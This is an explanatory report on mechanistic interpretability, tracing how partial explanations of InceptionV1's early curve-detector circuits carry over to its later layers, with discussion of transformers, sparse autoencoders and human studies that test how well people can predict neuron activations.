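# What partial mechanistic explanations of neural networks tell us about their later layers

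## Layers, features and what it means to explain part of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of trained neural networks to work out how the networks produce their outputs. Engineers design a network's training process but not the computation that results from it, so researchers have to discover that computation afterwards. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) compares this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

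Researchers have explained some parts of neural networks more fully than others. The best-known case is InceptionV1, a Google network that labels photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons close to this network's input that respond to curves, and traces how the network computes their responses. In later layers, the same network has to distinguish roughly a hundred kinds of dog. If the account of the curve neurons is correct, what does someone who understands it know about why the network labels a particular photograph "dog"?

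"Early layers" here means the layers nearest the input, and "later layers" means those closer to the output. Knowing how early layers detect curves presumably tells us something about how later layers recognize dogs, since dogs have curved outlines and round eyes. How much it tells us depends on what the layers in between do with the curves and on what we want to explain.

### What a layer computes

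A layer takes in a list of numbers and returns another list. Each number in the returned list belongs to one unit, or neuron. To get a unit's value, the layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a nonlinear function φ to the sum. The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes this as

out[j] = φ( Σₖ in[k] · w[k, j] )

where w[k, j] is the weight from input k to unit j. One of the inputs always has the value 1, and its weight, the bias, shifts the sum up or down. The usual choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The values that come out are the layer's activations. Weights stay the same once training is over; activations differ from input to input. Without the nonlinearity extra layers would be pointless, because a linear function of a linear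 function is just another linear function.

A network with n layers is then a composition of n functions:

f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)) …))

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, so networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything is hidden. They are writing mainly about training, but the point also applies to trained networks. A researcher can have every number in a later layer and still not understand what the layer is doing.

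The textbook has a toy example small enough to see through. The network computes "if x then y else z", where each of the three inputs is 1 (true) or 0 (false), with two units in a middle layer:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(−x + z)

output = σ(−5 + 10h₁ + 10h₂)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The unit h₁ is 1 exactly when x and y are both true, and h₂ is 1 exactly when x is false and z is true. If either unit is 1, the output is within about 0.7% of 1.

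The output layer here receives only h₁ and h₂. When x is true and y is false, both units are 0 whatever the value of z, so the output cannot depend on z in that case. The same holds at every depth of a plain composition. If a layer produces the same activations for two inputs, no later layer can distinguish them. We can therefore use an explanation of the early layers to put a limit on the information available to the later ones.

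This limit is loose, though. Changing the weight on h₁ from 10 to −10 leaves the first layer unchanged, but the output when x and y are both true drops from close to 1 to close to 0. Someone who had explained h₁ perfectly but looked at nothing else could not tell the two networks apart.

The textbook's authors chose those weights by hand so that they would make sense. Training gave something less tidy for the same task:

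h₁ = ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)

This h₁ is positive for every input except those where x is false and z is true, and it has a negative weight (−4.42) to the output, so it mostly pushes the output towards "false". The textbook says that even in this simple case it is hard to explain why the network works, and that realistic networks have too many parameters for anyone to try. The first claim seems too pessimistic, since there are only eight possible inputs and one can check them all by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability dispute the claim about realistic networks.

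### Skip connections and the residual stream

A plain composition is a fair picture of InceptionV1, where, as Olah and colleagues describe it, each neuron is a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer followed by a ReLU. Many other networks add skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the result. If vᵢ stands for the activations after layer i, the rule vᵢ = fᵢ(vᵢ₋₁) becomes

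vᵢ = vᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(vᵢ₋₁)

Current language models use the transformer architecture. A transformer first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, its embedding. At each token's position, the model then keeps a running total of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Each layer computes its output from the stream and adds it back. Attention layers, each made up of several "heads", move information between positions, while the MLP layers between them work on each position separately. Finally, the unembedding converts the stream into scores for the next token.

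A later layer of a transformer receives only what the earlier layers leave in the stream, but whatever a layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it. The output of layer 2 can therefore reach layer 40 without passing through the 37 layers between them. Elhage and colleagues show how to calculate the strength of such a connection by multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one. One path skips every layer and runs directly from the embedding to the unembedding. It seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", where the current word alone is a good guide to the next.

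So an early component of a transformer can affect the answer directly, and explaining that component explains a little of the output without involving any later layer. In InceptionV1, early components can affect the answer only through later layers. But a transformer's components have to share the limited dimensions of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that in a 50-layer transformer, the stream at layer 25 has about a hundred times as many neurons before it as it has dimensions, and they expect activations at such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

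### Features, circuits and mechanisms

Researchers use the word "feature" in more than one way. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* defines a feature as a property of the input that the activations encode. For example, the activations for the token "dog" might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines it as a direction in the space of activations, that is, a weighted combination of a layer's units. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) resolve this ambiguity with a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a vehicle, which carries information inside the system, and its content, which is what the information is about. In this report, "feature" means the content, a property of the input to which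 a unit or a direction in a layer's activations responds, such as a curve at a particular angle.

A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that compute something. For example, a neuron in a fairly late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cars because its weights connect it to window features at the top of its field of view and wheel features at the bottom. Olah and colleagues' glossary counts any subgraph of the network as a circuit, while *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) requires a circuit to implement a specific behaviour or function. The stricter usage is better, since otherwise any small group of weights would qualify.

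A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behaviour by naming the parts, what each does, and how they are organised to produce it. For the car neuron, the parts are the wheel and window features. Each raises the neuron's activation, and they are organised with the wheels below the windows. Williams and colleagues stress that such explanations support intervention. If the account of the car neuron is right, a picture with the wheels on the roof should activate the neuron less.

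Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time. One cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. InceptionV1 computes a clean car feature in one layer, then spreads it in the next layer over neurons that mainly respond to dogs. This makes the label "dog" harder to explain, because an active "dog neuron" may be responding to a car.

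This research often uses two tools, sparse autoencoders and ablation. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers at Anthropic used one to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see what changes. For example, researchers might set the car neuron to zero and check whether the probability of the label "car" falls.

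### Four ways of being partial

An explanation can be partial by depth, covering some layers and stopping there. The account of curves in InceptionV1 is the standard example.

An explanation can also be partial because it covers only some kinds of component. Elhage and colleagues got their clearest results from small transformers that had attention layers but no MLP layers, and they say they had much less success with MLPs. A full transformer alternates the two kinds of layer, so an explanation that covers only attention leaves gaps throughout the network, from the first layers to the last.

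An explanation may also hold only for some inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on the language model BERT. People looked at the texts that most strongly activated a given direction and said what it stood for. Their answers differed dramatically depending on which dataset the texts came from. Each answer may have described the direction's behaviour reasonably well on one dataset.

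Finally, an explanation may account for only a share of the measured behaviour. Researchers usually test this by replacing part of the network with a more readable model and measuring how much worse the network performs. When Gao and colleagues passed GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million entries, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Performance falls much more slowly than computing power, so a tenth is not the share of behaviour that the dictionary captured, and there is no simple way to convert it into that share. What a dictionary misses can include some of the layer's structure as well as noise. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which a simple linear formula predicted much of the error from the original activations.

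These kinds of gap are independent of one another. In a common experiment related to ablation, researchers run a language model on "the capital of France is" and overwrite some of its activations with those from "the capital of Italy is". By finding which replacements turn "Paris" into "Rome", they might follow the relevant information from the first layer to the last, and so leave no gap in depth. But their explanation would cover only one type of prompt, and it would miss whatever the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer must be a city. Similarly, "we understand the early layers" is true only if the explanation covers most of the components in those layers, most inputs and most of the activity, even though the sentence refers only to depth. Even for the curve neurons, Olah and colleagues mention many small weights whose role they don't know.

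### Three things to explain

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. The question about the dog photograph conflates three of them: what an early feature responds to, what a later feature responds to, and why the network gives the output it does.

According to Sharkey and colleagues, one can describe a component by what activates it or by what its activation causes, and should preferably do both. Much early research described only what activates a component. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) says the previous year's pictures of what neurons detect were "missing something important": how those neurons connect to what the network does in practice. Its example of such a connection is that detecting a floppy ear raises a probability in the network's final output.

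A researcher can learn some things about a later layer without first explaining the earlier ones. They can find out that a neuron responds to dog heads by looking at the images that activate it most, and they can ablate the neuron and see the probability of "dog" go down. Neither method requires understanding earlier features such as curves. But neither reveals the circuit that produces the neuron's response. This can matter because looking at top images can easily mislead, often suggesting a plausible interpretation even for a direction chosen at random. An account of how earlier features combine to drive the neuron provides an independent check on that interpretation.

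The inference is weaker in the other direction. In the toy network with the flipped weight, we could not predict the output from a full explanation of the first layer. To explain why a photograph gets the label "dog" and not "cat", we need to know which later features are active, and the sign and strength of their effect on each label. Knowledge of the curve neurons may well be part of that explanation, but it is not enough by itself.

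### Understanding a network, and a network that understands

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Hardly any explanation of a large network would meet the first standard, but an account of a few early neurons might already meet the second by helping an engineer modify them.

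This is people's understanding of a network, which is a separate matter from whether networks themselves understand anything. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models can understand in three ways, by forming features that work like concepts, by connecting these features into facts about the world, and by finding a compact circuit that replaces many memorised facts. They treat what people can come to understand with a model's help as a different question.

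The debate about networks is easy to confuse with the question about people because both draw on the same experiments. When Anthropic's researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described its own physical form as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model has something like a concept of the bridge, while for someone trying to explain the model, it is evidence about which direction in one of its layers drives text about the bridge.

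A person's understanding of a machine and the machine's understanding of its subject can each exist without the other. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A person can understand completely how this machine works, though the machine itself understands nothing. A small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) learned a compact method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards. If Beckmann and Queloz are right, the network understood modular addition before anyone understood the network. The question of whether a partial explanation amounts to understanding is about the person's understanding of the network.

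## The early layers of InceptionV1: an explanation that holds up

InceptionV1 is a 2014 network with about 10,000 neurons, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. From 2018, a team at OpenAI including Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata tried to reverse engineer it neuron by neuron. They published most of the results in 2020 and 2021 as a series of articles in Distill, an online journal. The network is tiny by current standards, and researchers have since re-examined the same neurons with better tools. The original work is still a good test case because a partial explanation of a network should succeed here if it succeeds anywhere.

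A researcher who starts with the early layers has only a few steps of computation to follow and few neurons to study. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron's small grid of weights at every position in the image. A neuron that responds to a vertical edge will respond to it anywhere in the image, and researchers can count it as one neuron instead of thousands.

### Sorting 1,056 neurons into families

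In 2020 the team published a survey of the first five layers, conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, which have 1,056 neurons between them. For each neuron, they looked at photographs that activated it and at a feature visualization, an image generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. They also looked at which neurons in the previous layer drive it and which in the next layer it drives. They then sorted the neurons by hand into families that respond to similar things.

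Most neurons in conv2d0 respond either to a contrast between two colours or to an edge at a particular angle. The edge neurons are called Gabor filters, and each responds only if a particular side of the edge is dark. Neurons in conv2d1 add up several Gabor filters, including pairs that are negatives of each other, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. About a quarter of the neurons in conv2d2 combine edges to detect longer lines, and others combine them to detect tiny curves and corners.

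By mixed3a, some neurons respond to larger curves, triangles, small circles and eyes. Others respond to an absence of colour. Almost all of their large weights are negative and come from colour neurons, so any colour switches them off. Some neurons in mixed3b respond to the boundaries of objects by combining several cues, including a change from fine detail to blur, as when a sharp object stands in front of an out-of-focus background. A few neurons in this layer respond crudely to very small heads.

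The team studied some of the 1,056 neurons for months and others for a few minutes, and described many of the families as categories of convenience. Sorting by hand did have an advantage over automatic labelling. One automatic method, which matches neurons to labelled objects, pairs neuron 372 in mixed3b with cats, but the neuron seems to respond to whiskers that point left. Still, the team could not neatly describe many neurons in mixed3b, such as some that respond to a part of an animal's body and to many other things. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) puts the team's coverage of early vision at about 80%.

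### Do the curve detectors detect curves?

The team studied ten neurons in mixed3b most closely. They seem to respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. But many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of them, neuron 379, are of clocks, so it could conceivably be a clock detector. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the neurons really detect curves, four about what the neurons respond to and three about their weights.

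The team began with feature visualization, generating images that activate a curve detector as strongly as possible. The images always showed curves, even when the team adjusted the procedure to favour variety. The procedure adds things to an image only because they raise the neuron's activation, so this is evidence that curves cause the activation and don't just accompany it. But we can learn little from these images about weaker activations, and most activations are weak.

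Photographs give a better idea of how neuron 379 ordinarily behaves. It is active in about 11% of cases. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Clear curves at the neuron's preferred angle activated it most strongly, imperfect curves less strongly, and curves more than 45 degrees from that angle least.

However, he had seen no curve at all in many of the images that weakly activated the neuron. When the team weighted images by their contribution to the neuron's average activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. I would have guessed a higher share for some of the best-studied neurons in the network.

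The researchers attributed most of the remainder to noise and labelling errors. When they visualised which mixed3a neurons had driven the response, they often found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This reply is reasonable but slightly circular, because it relies on the network's own earlier curve detectors to locate the curves.

Drawing the curves avoids the labelling problem, since the researchers know each curve's exact angle and radius. The best drawings raised a detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp corners had a weaker effect, which grew steadily as the researchers rounded them into curves. However, barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

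The fourth argument comes from rotating photographs that activate one of the detectors. As the photograph turns, that detector's activation gradually falls and its neighbour's rises, as we would expect if both respond to the same shape at different angles. Olah and colleagues write that together the detectors cover all 360 degrees, but the team's closer measurements show two large gaps and some smaller ones, partly filled by "double curve" neurons that respond to curves at two very different angles.

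This evidence doesn't rule out a rare second stimulus that also activates the neurons. But a clock detector would not respond so strongly to a plain drawn arc, and it would be odd for ten clock detectors to each respond to a different range of angles.

### How the weights build a curve

The other three arguments depend on how the network computes the response. Roughly, edges combine into lines and tiny curves, and these combine into larger curves. The last step, from the early curve detectors in mixed3a to the full ones in mixed3b, is the easiest to follow.

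A five-by-five grid of weights connects each early detector to each full detector. When the two have the same angle, the large positive weights form a curve at that angle, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The full detector's activation therefore rises when short pieces of curve, all at about the right angle, appear at successive points along a longer curve. When the two detectors have opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative.

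These negative weights probably explain a difference between the two layers. The early detectors have what the team calls echoes, meaning that they respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The full detectors have none. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that an early detector has an activation of 1 for its own curve and 0.2 for the opposite curve, and that a full detector takes the early detector at its own angle and subtracts the one at the opposite angle:

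its own curve: ReLU(1 − 0.2) = 0.8

the opposite curve: ReLU(0.2 − 1) = 0

The subtraction costs a little of the response to the right curve and removes the echo completely.

The connection between the two layers has two stages with a ReLU between them, but for this description the researchers multiply the two sets of weights together as if the ReLU were not there. They also leave out a long tail of small weights from other neurons. Both simplifications could be harmless, but we cannot tell from the description alone.

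### Setting the weights by hand

One way to test the description is to build a curve detector from it and see whether it works. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, one of the researchers set the weights without looking at those of the original network, and the result had around 50,000 parameters. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with the curve detectors.

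The team then showed both sets of neurons drawn curves with a range of radii and angles. The artificial curve detectors' responses approximated those of the natural ones across this range.

This is better evidence than a plausible explanation of the weights. People can easily imagine a pattern in a picture of 25 weights, but an imagined pattern is unlikely to produce a working curve detector. Shah considers the result powerful validation that at least the person who set the weights understands the curve detectors. The result also suggests that the long tail of small weights isn't needed to detect a clean curve.

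The match has limits. Different weights can give the same responses, so a working copy alone does not show that the original works the same way. Showing that also requires the patterns the team found in the original weights. Shah notes that the artificial detectors, unlike the originals, were not robust to colours and textures. The original neurons respond to a curve in fur or on a patterned plate, and the artificial ones reproduce only part of this ability. The explanation therefore covers clean curves well and curves in photographs less well. Some of those small weights may explain the difference, though this is a guess.

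The test also compared the handmade detectors only with InceptionV1's own neurons. It did not measure whether the network would label photographs as accurately with the handmade detectors in place of its own, which would test an explanation of something different.

### One description for a whole family

A person can hold an explanation of 50,000 parameters in mind only if most of them repeat, as they do in the early layers of InceptionV1. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows that many neurons in these layers are copies of one another apart from a simple change, such as a rotation.

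The mathematical term for this is equivariance. Let x be an image, f(x) the list of activations of the ten curve detectors, and g a rotation by one tenth of a turn. Then

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

In this equation, g rotates the image on the left side and moves each activation one place along the list on the right. So rotating the image by 36 degrees has the same effect as shifting each detector's activation to its neighbour. The equation holds only approximately in InceptionV1, because the symmetry came from training and was not built into the network.

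The same symmetry appears in the weights. If T rotates both an earlier neuron a and a later neuron b by the same amount, then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where the grid of weights on the right is itself a rotated version of the one on the left. Suppose that mixed3a and mixed3b each had exactly ten evenly spaced curve detectors. There would be 100 grids of weights between them, but only the difference in angle would matter, so ten grids would determine the other ninety. The saving grows when the neurons further back also come in rotated families. Shah puts the overall reduction in what one has to understand at about fifty times.

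Features also repeat across scale and hue. The arrangement of weights that makes a small circle out of small curves in one layer makes a large circle out of large curves in a later one, and some neurons are copies of each other in different hues. The researchers compare this to finding the same function pasted throughout a computer program, where "you only need to understand it once."

They also tried to use the idea to predict which features a new network would learn. They trained one, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which they forced half the neurons to come in sixteen rotated copies. In mixed3b, this network learned curve detectors, along with counterparts of several other rotated families from the original. Only the match in features counts as a successful prediction, since the researchers had imposed the rotated copies themselves. The result is encouraging, but the network classified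 images very badly, and the comparison seems to rest mostly on what the features look like.

Some families have members missing, and a copy may have slightly different wiring or a small exception of its own. Someone who relies on symmetry and studies only one member will miss these irregularities.

Rotated copies of the same feature are very common in the early layers but less prominent in later ones, where left–right mirror images become the main symmetry. Mirror symmetry only halves the number of features to explain. The early layers therefore have such a compact explanation partly because edges and curves occur at every angle, and we should not expect the same reduction for features such as dog heads.

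### The missing curve detectors

The gaps in the family of curve detectors stayed open until researchers had a way to look for features that no single neuron represents. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers that the 2020 survey had covered. In symbols, each one approximates a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

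where b is a constant, each d is a direction that can involve many neurons, and each f says how active that direction is. The dictionaries had between two and eight times as many directions as there were neurons to describe.

When Gorton repeated the earlier tests with drawn curves, some of the directions closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at angles those detectors did not cover. The network represented these curves across several neurons, so a survey of individual neurons could not find them.

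One example is neuron 359 in mixed3b, a double curve neuron. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each of the two curve angles and a leftover feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the leftover feature was a mistake by the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features at once. As the penalty increased, the leftover feature shrank and the two single-curve features grew. This fits her suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because a stronger penalty also pushes an autoencoder towards simpler features whether or not the network uses them.

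The autoencoder also split neurons outside the curve family into separate features. The survey had been unable to categorise neuron 44 in conv2d1, only the second layer of the network, and the autoencoder split it into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and edges. Neuron 376 in mixed3b had looked like a detector for boundaries with fur on one side, but the autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and a fur feature.

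The second case casts more doubt on the idea that the team had explained most of these layers. Neuron 44 was a known gap, since nobody had listed it as understood, but neuron 376 had a sensible description that turned out to merge two features. A coverage figure of 80% is a share of neurons, and a neuron like 376 counts as explained. The figure also cannot include the missing curve detectors, because they were never on the list of neurons to explain.

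Gorton calls her work "a very early report" and gives examples rather than a systematic count, so we don't know how many features the survey missed. Her own method also missed some. InceptionV1 divides its mixed layers into parallel branches that use grids of different sizes. In mixed3b, she first trained only on the branch with five-by-five grids, assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. When she later trained on all the branches together, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the five-by-five branch. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, which may be one reason they were comparatively easy to explain.

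Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, therefore trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers when he moved on to the next five, mixed4a to mixed4e. In mixed4d, features for animal parts typically drew between 40% and 60% of their strength from the five-by-five branch, so an explanation that covered only that branch would leave out about half of each feature's strength.

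### Ten features, or dozens, or one

A sparse autoencoder fills most of the gaps between the curve detectors by adding more detectors. Since angle is continuous, one could presumably keep adding them. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) argues that the neurons and the autoencoder features are both fragments of a single thing.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each dictionary entry one direction, so an entry can only be more or less active. Fel and colleagues instead give each entry a block of several directions. The size of the block's activation shows how strongly a feature is present, and the position within the block shows which version of the feature it is. For curves, they allowed a block 16 dimensions, and one block was active for curves at every angle.

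They then turned a drawn curve through a full circle and recorded the block's contribution to the layer's activations, m(θ), at each angle θ. After 360 degrees the curve is back where it started, so m(θ) traces a closed loop. Any such loop is a sum of simpler ones:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

where the a's and b's are fixed vectors. The term for k = 1 goes round once as the curve turns once, and so distinguishes every angle. The term for k = 2 goes round twice and is the same for a curve and its opposite. The first three terms account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% together. Fel and colleagues use the second term to explain an older observation, that some families of curve neurons repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360.

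If Fel and colleagues are right, the number of curve features in the layer differs from the earlier counts. The count of ten came from looking at neurons, and the larger count came from a tool that can only describe a continuous range by dividing it into pieces. They say the multiplicity of features is an artifact of the tool. That conclusion depends on their hypothesis that activations are sums of points from a few low-dimensional shapes. A 16-dimensional block can also represent much more than a single direction can, so it is less surprising that one block can cover all the angles. The concentration in the first three terms is more informative, because nothing constrained the block to so few terms.

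Researchers have revised their account of what these layers represent twice since 2020, even for curves, the features they had studied most. Their account of how the weights work has held up better. Short pieces of curve excite a detector for a longer curve at the same angle and inhibit one at the opposite angle, whether we describe the detectors as ten neurons or as ten positions on a loop. Researchers can fairly say they have explained how InceptionV1 detects a clean curve, but not that they have explained its first five layers, because nobody has a complete list of what those layers represent.

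Fel and colleagues predict that deeper layers of InceptionV1 will contain a richer code than the loop. They expect it to resemble the code in V4, a later area of the brain's visual system, which responds to the curvature of a boundary together with its position on the object.

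## The later layers of InceptionV1: where the same methods fall short

The layers in the 2020 survey hold only a small part of InceptionV1. In slides for a talk that year, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. He gave no figure for the later layers, but we can work one out if "early vision" means the 1,056 neurons of the survey:

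understood in the first five layers: 0.8 × 1,056 ≈ 845

understood in later layers: 3,000 − 845 = 2,155

neurons in later layers: 10,000 − 1,056 = 8,944

share understood in later layers: 2,155 / 8,944 ≈ 24%

Coverage therefore drops from four neurons in five in the early layers to about one in four in the later ones. The second figure depends on the network's total number of neurons, which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) put at roughly 7,000 in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. That total would raise the share of later neurons understood to about 36%. The two counts presumably include different parts of the network, but by either one the team understood a minority of the later neurons.

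This is the team's assessment of its own work, and Olah gave no criterion for understanding a neuron "quite well". He also divided reverse engineering into understanding the neurons and then understanding the weights between them, and the 3,000 neurons belong to the first step. Later in the same slides he wrote that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network." The team began with the early layers, so some of the gap may just reflect where they had spent their time.

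### Why depth makes the work harder

The first layer of InceptionV1 takes in pixels, so researchers can display a neuron's weights as a small picture and see what excites it. In every later layer, a weight connects two neurons, and researchers can't interpret it until they know what the earlier neuron responds to. An account of the twelfth layer may therefore depend on accounts of the eleven before it. For illustration, if researchers described a neuron correctly 90% of the time when they had described its inputs correctly, and never otherwise, they would be right about 59% of the time after five layers and about 28% after twelve. Real errors don't compound this simply, because researchers can also check a later neuron directly against photographs.

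Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are another obstacle. Some exist near the input, such as neuron 44 in the second layer, but they seem to become more common with depth. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) briefly describes each layer from mixed3a onwards. It recommends that readers start with mixed4c, which has neurons for palm trees, wheels and dogs on leashes. It first reports polysemantic neurons in mixed4d. Mixed4e has more mixtures, though many of them make visual sense, such as satellite dishes with sombreros. The images for mixed5a are harder to interpret, and those for mixed5b, the last layer in the series, are "mostly nonsensical collages".

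The neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs is in mixed4e. Olah and colleagues conclude that it responds to these as separate things rather than to a subtle property they share, because the images generated to activate it show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Even someone who understands this neuron perfectly can't tell from its activation whether there is a cat in the picture.

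Later layers can often resolve the ambiguity. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, the next layer can use other neurons to tell which one is present. A layer with n neurons also has a lot of room for superposition. It has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) suggests that concepts compete for this space, so how a network represents one concept depends on which others it represents. If he is right, researchers may need to know much of what a later layer represents before they can explain a single neuron in it.

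Finally, test images are harder to make. To draw test curves, the team only had to vary an angle and a radius. A dog's head also varies in breed, pose, fur and lighting, and it's not obvious how to vary these in small steps. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering heads from different angles with a 3D model, but they concede that some of their approaches take a lot of effort for features this abstract. They expected to rely more on arguments from the weights in later layers, but polysemantic neurons weaken those arguments the most.

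### Dog heads that face left and right

The team did explain some later neurons, and their best example is a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. Neuron 409 in mixed4b responds strongly to photographs of dogs' heads. Judging from the photographs alone, it could detect snouts across a wide field of view, or a kind of fur found only on heads. The generated image contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, so Olah concluded that the neuron responds to the combination.

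The circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers. Neurons in the next layer then combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. A neuron that detects a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side of the neck.

To see what the inhibition achieves, let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. A much simplified version of the circuit is

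left = ReLU(l − r)

right = ReLU(r − l)

either = left + right = |l − r|

The result is large when the evidence favours one direction and zero when it favours neither. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts would therefore score zero, although it might activate a neuron that only added up the parts. But a dog looking straight at the camera would also score zero in this version, so the real inhibition must be weaker, or something else must contribute. Olah and colleagues mention more direct routes from parts of the head to the later detectors, which bypass both pathways.

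The team also tested the account by removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck. According to Olah's slides, the network then misclassified animals that faced right. Unlike the test of the handmade curve detectors, this one links a neuron to the network's final answer. However, it doesn't show that the neuron's response arises in the way the team described. The team set weights by hand only as far as the curve detectors, and no comparable evidence supports their account of how the dog-head circuit is wired.

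### Asking people to predict activations

So far, the researchers who studied a neuron have also judged whether they understood it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, replaced this judgement with a test. They showed people reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, usually nine that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. The participants then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

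In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with generated images as references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% and 91%. Experts did no better than lay participants. Units that researchers had picked as especially clear were not significantly easier than random ones, which partly answers the worry that publications show only the neurons that make sense.

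Accuracy was fairly high across most layers, with no collapse towards the end of the network. This is hard to reconcile with Olah's estimate, which suggests a steep fall, but the task was much less demanding than his standard. Borowski and colleagues wanted to see how well people could do at best, so they took the two photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's range. With neuron 409, for example, someone who believed that it detected snouts and someone who believed that it detected whole dog heads would both choose the picture of the dog. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not explain how they had done it.

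Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine networks, including GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and much newer ones. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, though some had over ten times as many parameters.

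Zimmermann and colleagues also compared each layer's average score with its position in the network. For most of the networks, including GoogLeNet, they found no substantial correlation. The exceptions were two networks trained on 400 million images with CLIP, a method that learns from pictures and their captions. In both, people understood the later layers better than the early ones. The trend was far weaker when the same two architectures were trained on the much smaller ImageNet, so the team suggests that the larger dataset may improve the later layers at the expense of the early ones. The comparison omits the part of the network that is easiest to explain. The team left out the very first layers because researchers can read those from the weights, and in GoogLeNet they sampled only from mixed3a onwards.

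They then gave people a harder version of the task, using units from two networks, ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart. They kept the same reference images but chose two test photographs that produced less extreme activations, first at about the 99th percentile and then at the 95th and 85th. Accuracy fell steeply even at the first step, and with generated images people were close to guessing. Units that had been easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder one.

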